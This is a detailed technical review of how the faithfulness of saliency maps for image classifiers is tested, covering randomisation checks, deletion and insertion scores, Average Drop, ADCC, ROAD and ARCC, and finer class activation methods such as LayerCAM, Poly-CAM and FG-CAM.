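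### A reply to the randomisation test

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the images in the test may cause the failure. A picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network uses it and an untrained network also responds to it. Correct maps of both networks would therefore highlight the digit and look alike. Yona and Greenfeld think photographs with one large object in the centre could have a similar effect.

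To avoid this, they designed tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things. In one task, they added a rectangle, an empty circle or nothing to each picture of a digit, then trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify what they had added, if anything. Both were 99% accurate. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for the first network and the added shape for the second, and both maps looked different from the map of a random network.

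They then put pairs of small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, where only one determined the label. They trained a ResNet-18 on these pairs to about 77% accuracy. Its guided backpropagation maps highlighted only the relevant photograph, while the maps of a random network highlighted both.

An edge detector couldn't have done this, because it would mark the digit and the added shape in the same way for both networks. Guided backpropagation can therefore depend on what a network has learned. But the evidence is a set of example maps judged by eye, and for an ordinary photograph of one object, the map may still look the same whatever the network does.

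Yona and Greenfeld also conclude that the randomisation test may be too easy to pass to help choose between methods. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) still applies it to a new kind of image classifier and takes the large change in the maps as a sign that they highlight what the model uses. Passing the test isn't enough to show this, because a map can change whenever the weights change and still be wrong every time. Grad-CAM passes, but it also highlighted animals in the blind strip of the network that Taimeskhanov and colleagues built, where nothing could affect the output.

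Even Grad-CAM's pass depends on the measure of similarity. Adebayo and colleagues used several, and on one that compares the local structure of two pictures, Grad-CAM's maps for a large photograph classifier stayed about as similar to the originals as guided backpropagation's did. Smooth blobs may score as similar on such a measure even when they are in somewhat different places.

### Outlines in the TXUXI images

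TXUXI images usually contain several shapes, so they are more like Yona and Greenfeld's images than pictures of a single digit. But in Yona and Greenfeld's tasks, one of the objects is irrelevant, and a good map has to leave it out. If the label of a TXUXI image depends on all three kinds of shape, a method can do well by marking every shape it finds.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues don't state in the comparison which formula they used for the labels. When they returned to the varied textures in a later paper, *Meta-evaluating Stability Measures* (2024), they used the sine formula, which gives the three kinds of shape weights of 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18. If they used the same weights in the comparison, a map could get a high score without reflecting them. Suppose an image contains one shape of each kind, all the same size. A map that colours the three shapes equally has a third of its mass on each,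 so its MIN is 0.33 + 0.27 + 0.18 = 0.78, more than three times the best score in the study. When scores are as low as the published ones, locating the shapes matters far more than showing how much each one contributed.

Guided backpropagation could therefore have ranked first by tracing shapes. Its scores on the three backgrounds don't settle the question. It did best on natural textures, which have plenty of edges and should be hard for a pure edge detector. But an edge detector would also do worse on the black and white lines than on most textures, because the lines have the strongest edges possible.

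A simple test would be to give the network random weights, redraw the guided backpropagation maps and compute their MIN. If the score stayed near 0.245, the method would be finding the shapes without using what the network had learned. If it fell sharply, the original score would be much better evidence of faithfulness. The comparison includes neither this test nor the score of an edge detector.

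The later paper also gives a reason to be careful about the ground truth. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues trained a decision tree on the varied textures. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no rules. Here each rule checks the brightness of one pixel, so we can read off which pixels the tree used. The tree predicted the labels well, with an average error of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. But it used only a few pixels, scattered over the whole image, while the ground-truth map shows solid shapes, so a perfectly faithful map of this tree would get a very poor MIN.

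Convolutional networks look for local patterns, as the researchers point out, so it is much more plausible that they use the shapes. But the example weakens the general argument that a model that predicts the labels accurately must be using the shapes in the intended way.

### Why the class activation maps scored badly

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute the low scores of Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ to enlargement, citing the misalignment that Xia and colleagues found. The misalignment is real, but the comparison did not measure how much it lowered the scores.

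Something besides resolution seems to have lowered Grad-CAM's scores on the wood and the varied textures. All three datasets have the same kinds of shapes, and all three networks have the same design, so Grad-CAM's grid cells were the same size each time. The highest MIN that the grid allows should be about the same for all three. Grad-CAM reached 0.084 on the line pattern, so the limit must be at least that high. Its scores of 0.029 on the wood and 0.038 on the varied textures are less than half that, a drop that resolution can't explain.

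The EMD scores don't support the explanation. If they measure distance, Grad-CAM's misplaced mass on the wood was on average about 58 pixels from where it belonged, in an image 128 pixels wide. Blurring a 10×10 object over a 32-pixel cell moves the mass by less than 10 pixels on average. An error of 58 pixels would mean that Grad-CAM had often highlighted the wrong part of the image, unless the cells responded to areas very far from the ones they coloured. If the scores instead measure differences in brightness, they contain no information about enlargement.

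Another possible cause is the single weight for each feature map. The networks in the study end in a stack of fully connected layers, so the averaging fault that Draelos and Carin identified could affect Grad-CAM here. Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM also use a single weight for each map, so we can't measure its effect by comparing them with Grad-CAM.

SmoothGrad's results are further evidence that resolution alone doesn't explain the scores. It produces a separate value for every pixel, while Grad-CAM uses a small grid, yet SmoothGrad's maps matched the correct answer less well on all three datasets. Its MIN was 0.027 against Grad-CAM's 0.084 on the lines, 0.020 against 0.029 on the wood and 0.025 against 0.038 on the varied textures. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suspect that the noise SmoothGrad adds produced images unlike those the network had learned from.

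The study is good evidence that, on small shapes with wood or varied textures behind them, several backpropagation methods match the ground truth more closely pixel by pixel than Grad-CAM does. Someone who needs to know which of two neighbouring shapes a network used has a reason to prefer those methods. The study is much weaker evidence that coarse maps are unfaithful, because the low scores could come from the size of the cells, the averaged weights or networks that used something other than whole shapes. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wanted to identify methods with low fidelity so that researchers could stop working on them, but these results don't justify abandoning work on class activation maps.

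Two more experiments would separate the causes. Averaging every map over Grad-CAM's grid cells and then recomputing MIN would remove the effect of resolution, and running HiResCAM on the same networks would test the effect of the averaged weights.

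## Checking faithfulness on real images

MIN and EMD need a ground-truth map, which real photographs and scans lack. Researchers instead hide or restore parts of the image according to the saliency map and measure how the network's output changes.

Turning this idea into a score requires choosing which pixels to hide, in what order, and what to replace them with. These choices can determine which map scores best. Some of the resulting scores favour maps that highlight most of the image, others favour maps that highlight only tiny spots, and several hardly depend on grid cell size.

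### Deletion and insertion

The most common tests are deletion and insertion, which the developers of RISE popularised. Deletion has five steps:

1. Rank the pixels from most to least important according to the saliency map.
2. Replace the top few per cent with a fill, such as black.
3. Run the network on the altered image and record the probability of the class.
4. Repeat until only the fill is left.
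5. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve.

A small area is good because it means the probability fell early. Suppose a photograph of a dog is divided into four patches, and the network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9. If the map ranks the dog's face first, the probabilities after each removal might be 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, which gives an area of about 0.23. If the map ranks the face last, they might be 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives an area of about 0.76.

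Insertion starts with an image that is all fill and restores the most important pixels first. Here a large area is good because it means the network recognised the class early.

The two tests can disagree about a map even when both work as intended. If a photograph shows two similar dogs and the map marks only one, the map does well on insertion because restoring that dog is enough for the network to predict "dog", but it does badly on deletion because the other dog remains. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that a similar pair of scores, one for keeping the marked part of an input and one for removing it, can rank two explanations in opposite orders. They argue that the general idea of faithfulness doesn't settle which of these a good explanation should satisfy, so anyone who picks a score has to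 justify the choice by the explanation's purpose.

### What to put in the holes

The choice of fill also changes the results. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) scored more than 15 explanation methods on one ResNet-50 and repeated the deletion test with fills including black, average colours and random noise. The ranking of the methods depended heavily on the fill.

They prove that this happens even with a network that only multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing a pixel with zero changes that network's score by the weight times the pixel's value, so methods that estimate this product, such as integrated gradients and RISE, get the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise instead changes the score by the weight times the noise, whatever the pixel's value was, so the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do best. Two methods can therefore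 both describe the network correctly, and which one scores better depends on the fill.

Insertion rankings were much more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. It begins with an image unlike anything in the training set, and about 80% of the insertion score came from such images, while most of the deletion score came from images closer to the training data. Picard and colleagues conclude that insertion mostly measures how the network handles unnatural images.

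A more realistic fill is not a simple solution. Picard and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A faithful map would mark the snow, and the test would remove it. A realistic fill would replace it with new snow, so the probability of "husky" would stay high and the faithful map would get a bad score.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, found a better way to remove parts of an image from the calculation of a transformer, a type of network that divides an image into patches and combines information from them using a mechanism called attention. In a transformer-based classifier of breast MRI scans, they could block attention to a patch, which removes the patch without replacing it.

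| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black fill | Blocked attention |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

With black fill, Grad-CAM was hardly better than a random order, and HiResCAM was slightly worse. With blocked attention, both were clearly better than random. The black fill probably damaged the images so much that the order of removal made little difference. A near-tie with random in a deletion test may therefore result from the fill.

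Grad-CAM's maps were more diffuse than HiResCAM's, but it also scored higher on insertion with blocked attention (0.637 against 0.583), so a more diffuse map can do better on both tests. This doesn't contradict Draelos and Carin's proof, because their guarantee for HiResCAM doesn't cover this network. The classifier was right only 57% of the time, and the ranking might be different for a more accurate one.

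Researchers now often use several fills. *Learn to Rank* (2026) averages its scores over black, average-colour and blurred fills. This makes the result less dependent on any one fill, but it can't remove an error that all the fills share. *Learn to Rank* and *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) both report insertion minus deletion as a single measure of faithfulness.

### Average Drop and the map of ones

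Average Drop uses the saliency map as a dimmer. The software scales the map to lie between 0 and 1, multiplies each pixel of the image by the map's value there, and runs the network on the result. If y is the probability for the full image and o is the probability for the dimmed one, then

drop = max(0, y − o) / y

and Average Drop is the mean over many images. Lower is better. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the drop is 33%.

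Domeniconi and colleagues print the formula with o in the denominator instead of y. A fall from 0.9 to 0.1 would then count as a drop of 800% instead of 89%. This is probably a printing error, because their other formulas need a value between 0 and 1.

A map can get a nearly perfect score by dimming almost nothing. Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* with Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except at one corner pixel. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, Fake-CAM had an Average Drop of 0.4% with a ResNet-50, compared with 8.6% for Score-CAM, the best real method, and 33.0% for Grad-CAM.

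Average Drop therefore favours broad maps. On the ResNet-50, Grad-CAM++'s maps were about twice as bright on average as Grad-CAM's, and its Average Drop was 12.8%. Other factors also affect Average Drop. On VGG-16, Score-CAM's maps were darker than Grad-CAM++'s, but its Average Drop was lower (26.1% against 32.9%).

### ADCC and the half-grey map

Poppi and colleagues tried to fix this by combining Average Drop with two other scores. Complexity is the map's average brightness, and lower is better. Coherency measures whether the map stays the same when the method runs again on the dimmed image. It is the correlation between the two maps, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The combined score, ADCC, is the harmonic mean of all three, with Complexity and Average Drop subtracted from 1 so that higher is always better:

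ADCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/(1 − Average Drop) )

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any one of its terms is. One of those terms is 1 − Complexity. Fake-CAM has a Complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is almost 0.

Domeniconi and colleagues got around this with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1, which stop the software from rescaling the 0.5 values. The dimmed image is then the whole photograph at half brightness, which a network can often still recognise. If the probability doesn't fall and the map stays the same, ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1) = 0.75. The table compares this with the scores that Poppi and colleagues measured on a ResNet-50.

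| Map | Average brightness | Average Drop | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake-CAM | 100% | 0.4% | 0.00 |
| Half-grey, if the probability doesn't fall | 50% | 0% | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM | 22% | 33.0% | 0.75 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 44% | 12.8% | 0.76 |
| Score-CAM | 42% | 8.6% | 0.78 |

A map with no information about the image can therefore match Grad-CAM. Domeniconi and colleagues confirmed this on 1,000 ImageNet images and four networks, where the half-grey map's scores were comparable to those of real methods. If a network lost no confidence when images were dimmed to 30% brightness, a darker grey map with the value 0.3 would score 0.875, higher than any real method scored on any of the six networks that Poppi and colleagues tested.

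Coherency doesn't help to catch these maps. A method that ignores the network and always draws the same picture is perfectly coherent.

### ROAD

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) introduced ROAD (Remove and Debias) in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* to improve on an older test, ROAR. ROAR removes the important pixels from the training images and trains a new network on what is left. Retraining gets the network used to images with missing pixels, so a loss of accuracy should be due to the missing information.

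But the hole itself can reveal the answer. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map marks the object, so the test cuts a hole on that side, and the new network can learn to answer from the hole's position. Its accuracy then stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

Rong and colleagues therefore fill each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels, which makes the hole's outline hard to detect. They found that this fill let them skip the retraining without changing the results much, which saves up to 99% of the computation.

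Domeniconi and colleagues compute the ROAD score by removing 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels, once starting with the least important and once starting with the most important:

ROAD = average of (probability after removing the least important − probability after removing the most important)

A high ROAD score is good. In the experiment, maps of random values, half-grey maps and maps of ones all scored low, as they should.

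ROAD depends only on how a map ranks the pixels by value. Domeniconi and colleagues showed this by raising every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8. This turns 0.1 into 0.75 and 0.01 into 0.56, so nearly black areas become bright and the map appears to mark most of the image. The ranking stays the same, and the ROAD score stayed at 0.71. Yet a viewer would draw very different conclusions from the two maps about how much of the image the network used. Deletion and insertion have the same limitation because they also use only the ranking.

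ROAD's blended fill may also favour smooth maps over speckled ones, even when the speckles mark the right pixels. When a speckled gradient map removes isolated pixels, the blend restores them almost perfectly from their neighbours, so the probability hardly falls, but it cannot restore the detail inside a solid block removed by a class activation map.

### ARCC

ARCC is ADCC with ROAD in place of Average Drop:

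ARCC = 3 / ( 1/Coherency + 1/(1 − Complexity) + 1/ROAD )

Brightening the Grad-CAM++ map left its ROAD score unchanged but lowered its ARCC score from 0.83 to 0.63. Domeniconi and colleagues count this sensitivity as an advantage, which it is if the aim is to stop people from publishing maps that colour the whole image.

But the same sensitivity means that darkening a map can raise its ARCC. With ROAD at 0.71 and Coherency at 0.95, reducing the average brightness from 0.4 to 0.05 would raise ARCC from 0.73 to 0.85. Raising the map's values to a high power has roughly this effect, because it leaves only the brightest spots visible. Coherency might change too, so the gain could be smaller. Still, a higher ARCC doesn't necessarily mean that a map ranks the evidence more accurately. This matters for RefineCAM, a map-sharpening method that Domeniconi and colleagues evaluate with ARCC.

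The printed formula also fails when ROAD is negative, which happens if a map ranks the pixels in roughly the wrong order. For example, a Coherency of 1, a Complexity of 0.2 and a ROAD of −0.5 give an ARCC of 12. The software needs a rule for these cases, such as treating negative values as zero.

### How coarse maps fare

Grid cells larger than the object make a map's MIN score much worse but have little effect on its deletion score. Suppose a network relies on a 10×10-pixel object in a 224×224-pixel image. Deletion removes the object after 0.2% of the pixels if it follows a perfect map, and after 2% if it follows a 7×7 map that marks the right cell. Even if the probability drops from 1 to 0 at that point, the areas under the two deletion curves differ by only about 0.02. For comparison, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ differed by 0.034 on deletion in the ResNet-50 results of Poppi and colleagues.

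ROAD is even less sensitive to resolution. In Domeniconi and colleagues' version, the first step removes 20% of the pixels, or about ten cells of a 7×7 grid. By then the object is gone with either map, so the scores don't distinguish them. These scores are useful for checking whether a coarse map highlights the right place, but they are poor evidence for or against extra detail.

| Score | What it depends on | Kind of map it favours |
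|---|---|---|
| Average Drop | Brightness | Broad |
| Complexity | Brightness | Small or dark |
| ADCC | Brightness and stability | Any map that is fairly dark but leaves the image recognisable |
| Deletion, insertion | Order of the pixels | No direct preference for broad or small |
| ROAD | Order of the pixels | Probably smooth rather than speckled |
| ARCC | Order, brightness and stability | Small, if ROAD and Coherency are equal |

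Authors sometimes explain their results by the size of the highlighted region. *DecomCAM* (2024) attributes Grad-CAM++'s better score on a removal test to its larger regions. *Abs-CAM* (2022) credits its own low deletion score partly to more concentrated maps. Concentration can't be the whole reason in a standard deletion test, because making a map look more concentrated doesn't change the score if the ranking of its pixels stays the same.

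Results for individual methods don't always agree either. *Abs-CAM* reports that Grad-CAM did better than Grad-CAM++ on both deletion and insertion, while Poppi and colleagues found the opposite on all six of their networks. Differences in the networks or the fill could explain the disagreement.

### Comparing the scores with known answers

Constructed images can be used to test the scores themselves. Domeniconi and colleagues ran ten explanation methods on four networks, using their own images of shapes and the computer-drawn birds of FunnyBirds, and measured how well each score correlated with the known answers. ARCC had the highest correlation on the shapes and was about equal to ROAD on the birds. Average Drop had the lowest correlation on both.

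The result for Average Drop is convincing because it was the same on two very different datasets. ARCC's lead over ROAD is less convincing. On the shapes, the researchers measured a map's quality by its cosine similarity to the ground truth, which penalises maps that spread beyond a small shape. A map that spreads its colour evenly over a 32×32 cell containing a 10×10 shape scores only 0.31. ARCC also penalises bright, broad maps, so this shared penalty may explain part of its lead. ARCC had no clear lead on FunnyBirds, where the score is based on whole body parts and so depends less on exact edges.

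In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) trained decision trees, whose rules anyone can read, on the AIXI and TXUXI images. For each image, they marked the pixels that the tree had checked and evaluated this explanation with four fidelity metrics. They reasoned that the explanation was perfect, so any score below the maximum was an error in the metric.

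| Score | Perfect value | Black background | Varied textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

The first two scores correlate the importance of the removed pixels with the change in the output. Region Perturbation measures the average fall in the output as the most important regions are removed, much like deletion. Infidelity measures the squared error in predicting the change in output from the map's values. The researchers say the best score is 30% off and conclude that none is reliable enough for real use. Going by the averages in their tables, the best score is 21% off on black backgrounds and 51% off on textures.

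This conclusion is probably too harsh. The explanations identified exactly which pixels the tree checked, but each pixel's importance came from how well its rule separated the training images. That can differ from how much the pixel affected the output for one image, and three of the four scores depend on these importance values. Region Perturbation can also be low for a perfect map, because it can reach 1 only if the output starts at 1 and collapses as soon as the test begins.

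The fall from 0.79 to 0.30 is more worrying, because the explanations were of the same kind on both backgrounds. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues attribute it to unnatural images, since blacked-out regions stand out more on a texture than on black. These regions can't disrupt a tree the way they can disrupt a convolutional network, because the tree uses only a few pixels. But if blacking out a pixel sends the tree down another branch, pixels outside the explanation can start to affect its output. In either case, changing only the background can change a score a lot.

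### Agreement from one image to the next

Doubts about these scores go back to at least 2019, when Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues tested, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, whether each score ranks explanation methods in the same order on different images. They adapted the test from psychology, where it measures whether different examiners rank the same people in the same order. A value of 1 means the ranking is the same for every image, and 0 means the rankings are random. Researchers often consider values below 0.65 unreliable. The highest value for any score was 0.48, and it fell to 0.37 without the edge detector that they had included as a baseline.

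The experiment used one small network and images of 32×32 pixels, so other networks may give better agreement. But the result shows why a score averaged over thousands of images can look precise and still be a poor guide to a single map. A hospital deciding whether to trust the map of one patient's scan needs a score that is reliable for individual maps.

The ranking of the methods also depended on the order of removal. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with the average colour, starting with the most important, multiplying the gradient by the input was the best method. When they started with the least important, it was the worst, and the edge detector was among the best. An edge detector gives low values to plain areas such as sky, which lose little information when replaced with a flat colour.

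ROAD may share this weakness. Half of its score comes from removing the least important pixels, and a blend of the surroundings reproduces plain sky almost exactly. Domeniconi and colleagues did not include an edge detector among the trivial maps they tested, so it isn't clear how well one would do.

Later tests have been more consistent. In *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024) arranged four photographs in a square, two from one class and two from others, and measured the share of a map's positive importance that fell on the photographs of the right class. The agreement between images with a ResNet-50 was 0.88 for tabby cats and sports cars, and 0.71 for ImageNet as a whole. With a smaller network, VGG11, it was below 0.6.

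This test doesn't remove pixels, so there is no need to choose what replaces them. It is also easy for coarse maps because each photograph covers a large area. But as Fresz and colleagues point out, a map that marks a single pixel in the right photograph gets a perfect score. Even a reliable score can therefore give very little information about what the network used.

### Why an outline of the tumour is not enough

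A map can match a region marked by an expert more closely without being more faithful. In the brain-tumour study by Akter and colleagues, an extra training objective improved localisation but not faithfulness overall. The first two rows of the table give measures of localisation, and the rest give measures of faithfulness.

| | Normal training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest pixel inside the tumour (pointing game) | 27.24% | 36.02% |
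| Share of the map inside the tumour | 11.17% | 18.01% |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| IROF (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

IROF resembles deletion, except that it divides the image into regions of similar pixels (70 in this study) and removes whole regions in order of their average importance.

The researchers repeated the experiment on five groups of patients. The changes in insertion and deletion were both smaller than the typical variation between the groups.

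The insertion and deletion scores also both rose by 0.05, so insertion minus deletion was 0.37 for both networks. We would expect this if the second network gave higher probabilities to partly hidden scans, with no change in how well the maps ranked the evidence. The unchanged IROF is also consistent with this explanation.

The results for the three types of tumour show how much a network's biases can affect these scores. For meningiomas, the first network scored 0.96 on insertion and 0.69 on deletion, so its probability for "meningioma" stayed high even with much of the scan missing. For pituitary tumours, it scored 0.43 and 0.07. The network apparently tends to predict "meningioma" when a scan is damaged. If so, removing almost anything from a scan of a pituitary tumour would lower the probability of the right answer, and the map would get a good deletion score whatever it marked.

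The pituitary maps also had the best IROF of the three types, at 0.91, although only 3% of their total was inside the tumour. The network's habit may have inflated the IROF, so it doesn't prove that the maps were faithful. Comparing the maps with the tumour's outline can't show whether they were faithful either, because the outline contains no information about the network.

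## Getting finer maps and testing whether they are more faithful

The easiest way to get a finer class activation map is to take it from an earlier layer of the network, where the grid is larger. Such maps are usually noisy and only loosely tied to the class, so researchers have developed methods to keep the detail and remove the noise. None of these methods requires retraining the classifier, but some take much more work than others.

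| Approach | Example | Where the detail comes from | Extra work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a shallower layer | Any CAM method | A larger grid | Almost none |
| Weight each position separately | LayerCAM (2021) | A larger grid | Almost none |
| Combine several layers | Poly-CAM (2022), FG-CAM (2023), RefineCAM (2026) | Shallow layers, guided by deep ones | From a few extra maps to thousands of runs |
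| Use several image sizes | CAMERAS (2021) | Enlarged copies of the image | One run per size |
| Sharpen the features | FeatUp (2024) | Shifted copies of the image, and the image's own colours | Training a second, small network |

Poly-CAM does slightly better than ordinary last-layer maps on tests that alter the image. The papers on FG-CAM and RefineCAM don't include that comparison, and there appears to be no published MIN or EMD score for any method in the table.

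### Moving to a shallower layer

In a ResNet, going back three stages from the last layer enlarges the grid from 7×7 to 56×56, so each cell covers 4×4 pixels instead of 32×32. Most software lets the user choose the layer, so the change takes one line of code.

In *POLY-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) compared maps from five layers of two networks on 2,000 ImageNet photographs. They scored the maps by insertion minus deletion, where higher is better. The table also includes scores for Poly-CAM, their method for combining layers.

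| Finest layer used | VGG-16 grid | That layer alone | Poly-CAM | ResNet-50 grid | That layer alone | Poly-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 14×14 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 7×7 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| One stage earlier | 28×28 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 14×14 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Two stages earlier | 56×56 | 0.34 | 0.45 | 28×28 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Three stages earlier | 112×112 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 56×56 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| Four stages earlier | 224×224 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 112×112 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

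On VGG-16, the single-layer score falls with each step back to an earlier layer. On ResNet-50, it rises from 0.33 at the last layer to 0.39 at the 14×14 grid, which equals Poly-CAM's best score, and falls below the last layer's score only at 56×56. So going back one stage is worth trying on a ResNet.

Most of the fall on VGG-16 comes from the insertion score. The 56×56 map had a better deletion score than the last-layer map (0.14 against 0.18) but a much worse insertion score (0.48 against 0.60). Removing the pixels it marked hurt the prediction, but restoring them was not enough for the network to recognise the object.

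Shallow layers respond to edges and textures anywhere in the image. A feature map that detects vertical edges marks a dog's legs and the fence behind it. Most CAM methods give each feature map a single weight, so they brighten both the legs and the fence or neither. In *Empowering CAM-Based Methods with Capability to Generate Fine-Grained and High-Faithfulness Explanations*, Qiu, Jin and Zhang (2023) found that Grad-CAM's insertion-minus-deletion score on a VGG-16 fell from 0.29 on a 14×14 grid to 0.11 on 28×28 and 0.06 on 56×56.

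Grad-CAM's map is finest at the input layer, where the only feature maps are the red, green and blue values of the pixels. Grad-CAM gives each colour a single weight, so the map can only be a greyscale copy of the photograph. In *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025), Grad-CAM's localisation at this layer was close to random, and deleting the pixels it ranked highest lowered the classifier's confidence less than with any other method tested.

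### A weight for every position

LayerCAM gives each cell of each feature map its own weight, which is the gradient there if it is positive and zero if it is negative:

L(x, y) = ReLU( Σₖ max(0, ∂score / ∂Aₖ(x, y)) × Aₖ(x, y) )

LayerCAM is HiResCAM without the negative gradients, so it can make a cell with no net effect on the score look like strong evidence. If two feature maps are active in the same cell, and one raises the score by 8 while the other lowers it by 8, HiResCAM gives the cell 0, which is its true contribution in a network that meets Draelos and Carin's conditions. LayerCAM gives the same cell 8 because it leaves out the negative contribution.

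Still, separate weights help a lot in shallow layers. In the experiment by Qiu and colleagues, LayerCAM scored 0.47 on the 14×14 grid, 0.45 on 28×28 and 0.43 on 56×56. Grad-CAM used the same feature maps and fell to 0.06, so most of its drop came from the single weight rather than the layer. Qiu and colleagues attribute LayerCAM's smaller decline to the gradients, which become noisy and discontinuous as they pass back through more layers.

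LayerCAM's advantage over ordinary last-layer maps is much smaller. Englebert and colleagues tested a version of LayerCAM that combines several layers, and on VGG-16 it scored 0.44, against 0.40 for Grad-CAM at the last layer. On ResNet-50, both scored 0.35.

### Poly-CAM

Poly-CAM starts with a coarse map and uses earlier layers to decide where the evidence lies within each cell. It has six steps:

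1. Make an ordinary class activation map from the last layer.
2. Enlarge it to the grid of the next layer back.
3. Make a class activation map from that layer too.
4. Divide each value in this finer map by the average of its block, which is the group of cells that one coarse cell covers.
5. Multiply the two maps cell by cell.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with the next layer back.

If M is the map from one layer and P is the combined map so far, each round computes

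new P = (M / block average of M) × enlarged P

For example, suppose a coarse cell has the value 8 and covers four finer cells with the values 3, 1, 0 and 0. Their average is 1, so dividing by it changes nothing, and the product is 24, 8, 0 and 0. The average of the new values is still 8, so the block keeps its share of the evidence. If the finer values were 0.03, 0.01, 0 and 0, the result would be the same. The deep layer decides how much a block matters, and the shallow layer only decides where in the block to put it. (The actual method interpolates between cells, so the shares are only approximately equal.)

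When Englebert and colleagues left out the division, the maps highlighted only a few high-contrast details, such as eyes, mouths and beaks, and missed other important parts of the animal.

Poly-CAM cannot correct colour that the last layer put in the wrong place. A cell in the last layer often responds mainly to pixels outside its own block, as Kim and colleagues measured on VGG-16. If the evidence is in the next block, Poly-CAM will precisely mark the strongest edges in the wrong block.

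Poly-CAM weights each feature map by using it as a mask on the image, as Score-CAM does. One version keeps only the region the map highlights, another hides that region, and a third combines the two results. The five VGG-16 layers contain 1,472 feature maps, so the combined version needs about 2,900 runs of the network to explain one photograph.

The combined version of Poly-CAM had an insertion score of 0.67 and a deletion score of 0.28 on ResNet-50, compared with 0.65 and 0.31 for Grad-CAM. On VGG-16, the scores were 0.61 and 0.15, compared with 0.58 and 0.18. These are modest gains over last-layer maps, and they may not come from the finer detail in Poly-CAM's maps, because RISE, whose maps are smooth, had the same scores on ResNet-50.

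The choice of fill may also have helped Poly-CAM. Englebert and colleagues replaced pixels with a lightly blurred copy of the photograph. Blurring hardly changes a plain area such as sky, but it destroys edges and fine texture, which shallow layers respond to. A method that moves the colour onto edges could therefore score better on this test even if the network also relied on the plain areas. Repeating the comparison with other fills would show whether this happened.

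Englebert and colleagues also say that Poly-CAM localises features more precisely than earlier methods, but they judged this by eye. In a photograph of oranges with a smile drawn on them, Poly-CAM marked the fruit and left out the smile. In an X-ray of a broken bone, it picked out small bone fragments and irregular edges, where the ordinary CAM covered a large area around the fracture. The ordinary CAM was still good enough to show that the network seemed to rely on the plaster cast, even in an X-ray with no fracture.

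### FG-CAM

FG-CAM (Fine-Grained CAM) follows the network's own connections backwards from the last layer, so it doesn't have to assume that the evidence lies inside a cell's block. It works in three stages:

1. Multiply each feature map in the last layer by its Grad-CAM or Score-CAM weight, but don't add the maps together yet.
2. Pass every value back to the previous layer, dividing it among the inputs that helped produce it. Continue to the layer with the desired grid.
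3. Add up the resulting maps and replace negative values with zero.

In stage 2, each input i receives a share of the importance of each later value j:

share = (positive weight × activation of i) / (sum of the same product over all inputs to j)

Suppose a value with an importance of 6 has three inputs. Their activations are 2, 1 and 4, and their weights are 1, 4 and −1, so they contribute 2, 4 and −4. FG-CAM ignores the negative contribution and divides the 6 in the ratio 2 to 4, so the inputs receive 2, 4 and 0. This is a standard rule in LRP, and FG-CAM is in effect LRP that starts from a class activation map. It can continue to the pixels, where a slightly different rule allows for negative values.

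Qiu and colleagues also propose a version that removes noise before stage 2. It uses singular value decomposition to break the weighted feature maps into simpler patterns, then keeps the strongest tenth. These are the results on a 56×56 grid with VGG-16. The last column gives the share of the map inside a box around the object, a measure of localisation.

| Method | Insertion | Deletion | Insertion minus deletion | Share inside the box |
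|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| LayerCAM | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.43 | 0.48 |
| FG-CAM with Grad-CAM weights | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.51 |
| The same, with noise removed | 0.60 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.65 |

FG-CAM is clearly better than the other methods at this resolution. But Qiu and colleagues don't give scores for ordinary maps from the last layer, so we can't tell whether FG-CAM is more faithful than the coarse map it starts from. We can't use Englebert and colleagues' last-layer scores instead, because they used a different version of VGG-16 and a much weaker blur.

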